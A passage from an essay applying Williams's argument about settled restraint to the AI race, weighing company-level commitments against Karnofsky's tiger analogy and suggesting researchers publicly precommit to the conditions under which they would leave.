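Competition between AI companies partly resembles the escalating conflicts in which Williams wanted people to have a settled disposition to hold back. Each company can defend its next model by pointing to what its rivals have released, and even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the resulting race "a bad thing". Anthropic's old commitments were the kind of restraint Williams had in mind, because rivals could predict them. A policy of matching competitors is easier to keep, but it can't start an improvement, so if every company follows it, they may all stay where they are.

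The argument fits less well if Karnofsky is right that many rivals are racing because they want to win, not because they are afraid. He compared Anthropic to a person surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who doesn't betray anybody by fighting them. Rivals also can't easily check whether a company is holding back, since they see the models it releases but not the ones it is training.

Another difference favours holding back. The president in the earlier example at least stopped an attack with each raid. Building a dangerous AI first does not stop a company's rivals from building one, and its own AI could cause the disaster the company fears from theirs. Being first helps only if the company uses its lead to make AI safer or to persuade the others to stop.

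Williams's argument may apply better to employees. If most of a company's researchers would predictably refuse to start a self-improving system before they understood it, executives could not easily abandon that limit when a rival pulled ahead. One or two refusers would make little difference, because the company could replace them. The researchers would also have to keep to their limit when a lot of money depended on crossing it. Carlsmith thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. MacAskill advises people who fear that a lucrative career will corrupt them to declare their intentions so widely that changing them would be deeply embarrassing. A researcher who takes the job could do the same by announcing, before she owns any shares, what would make her leave.
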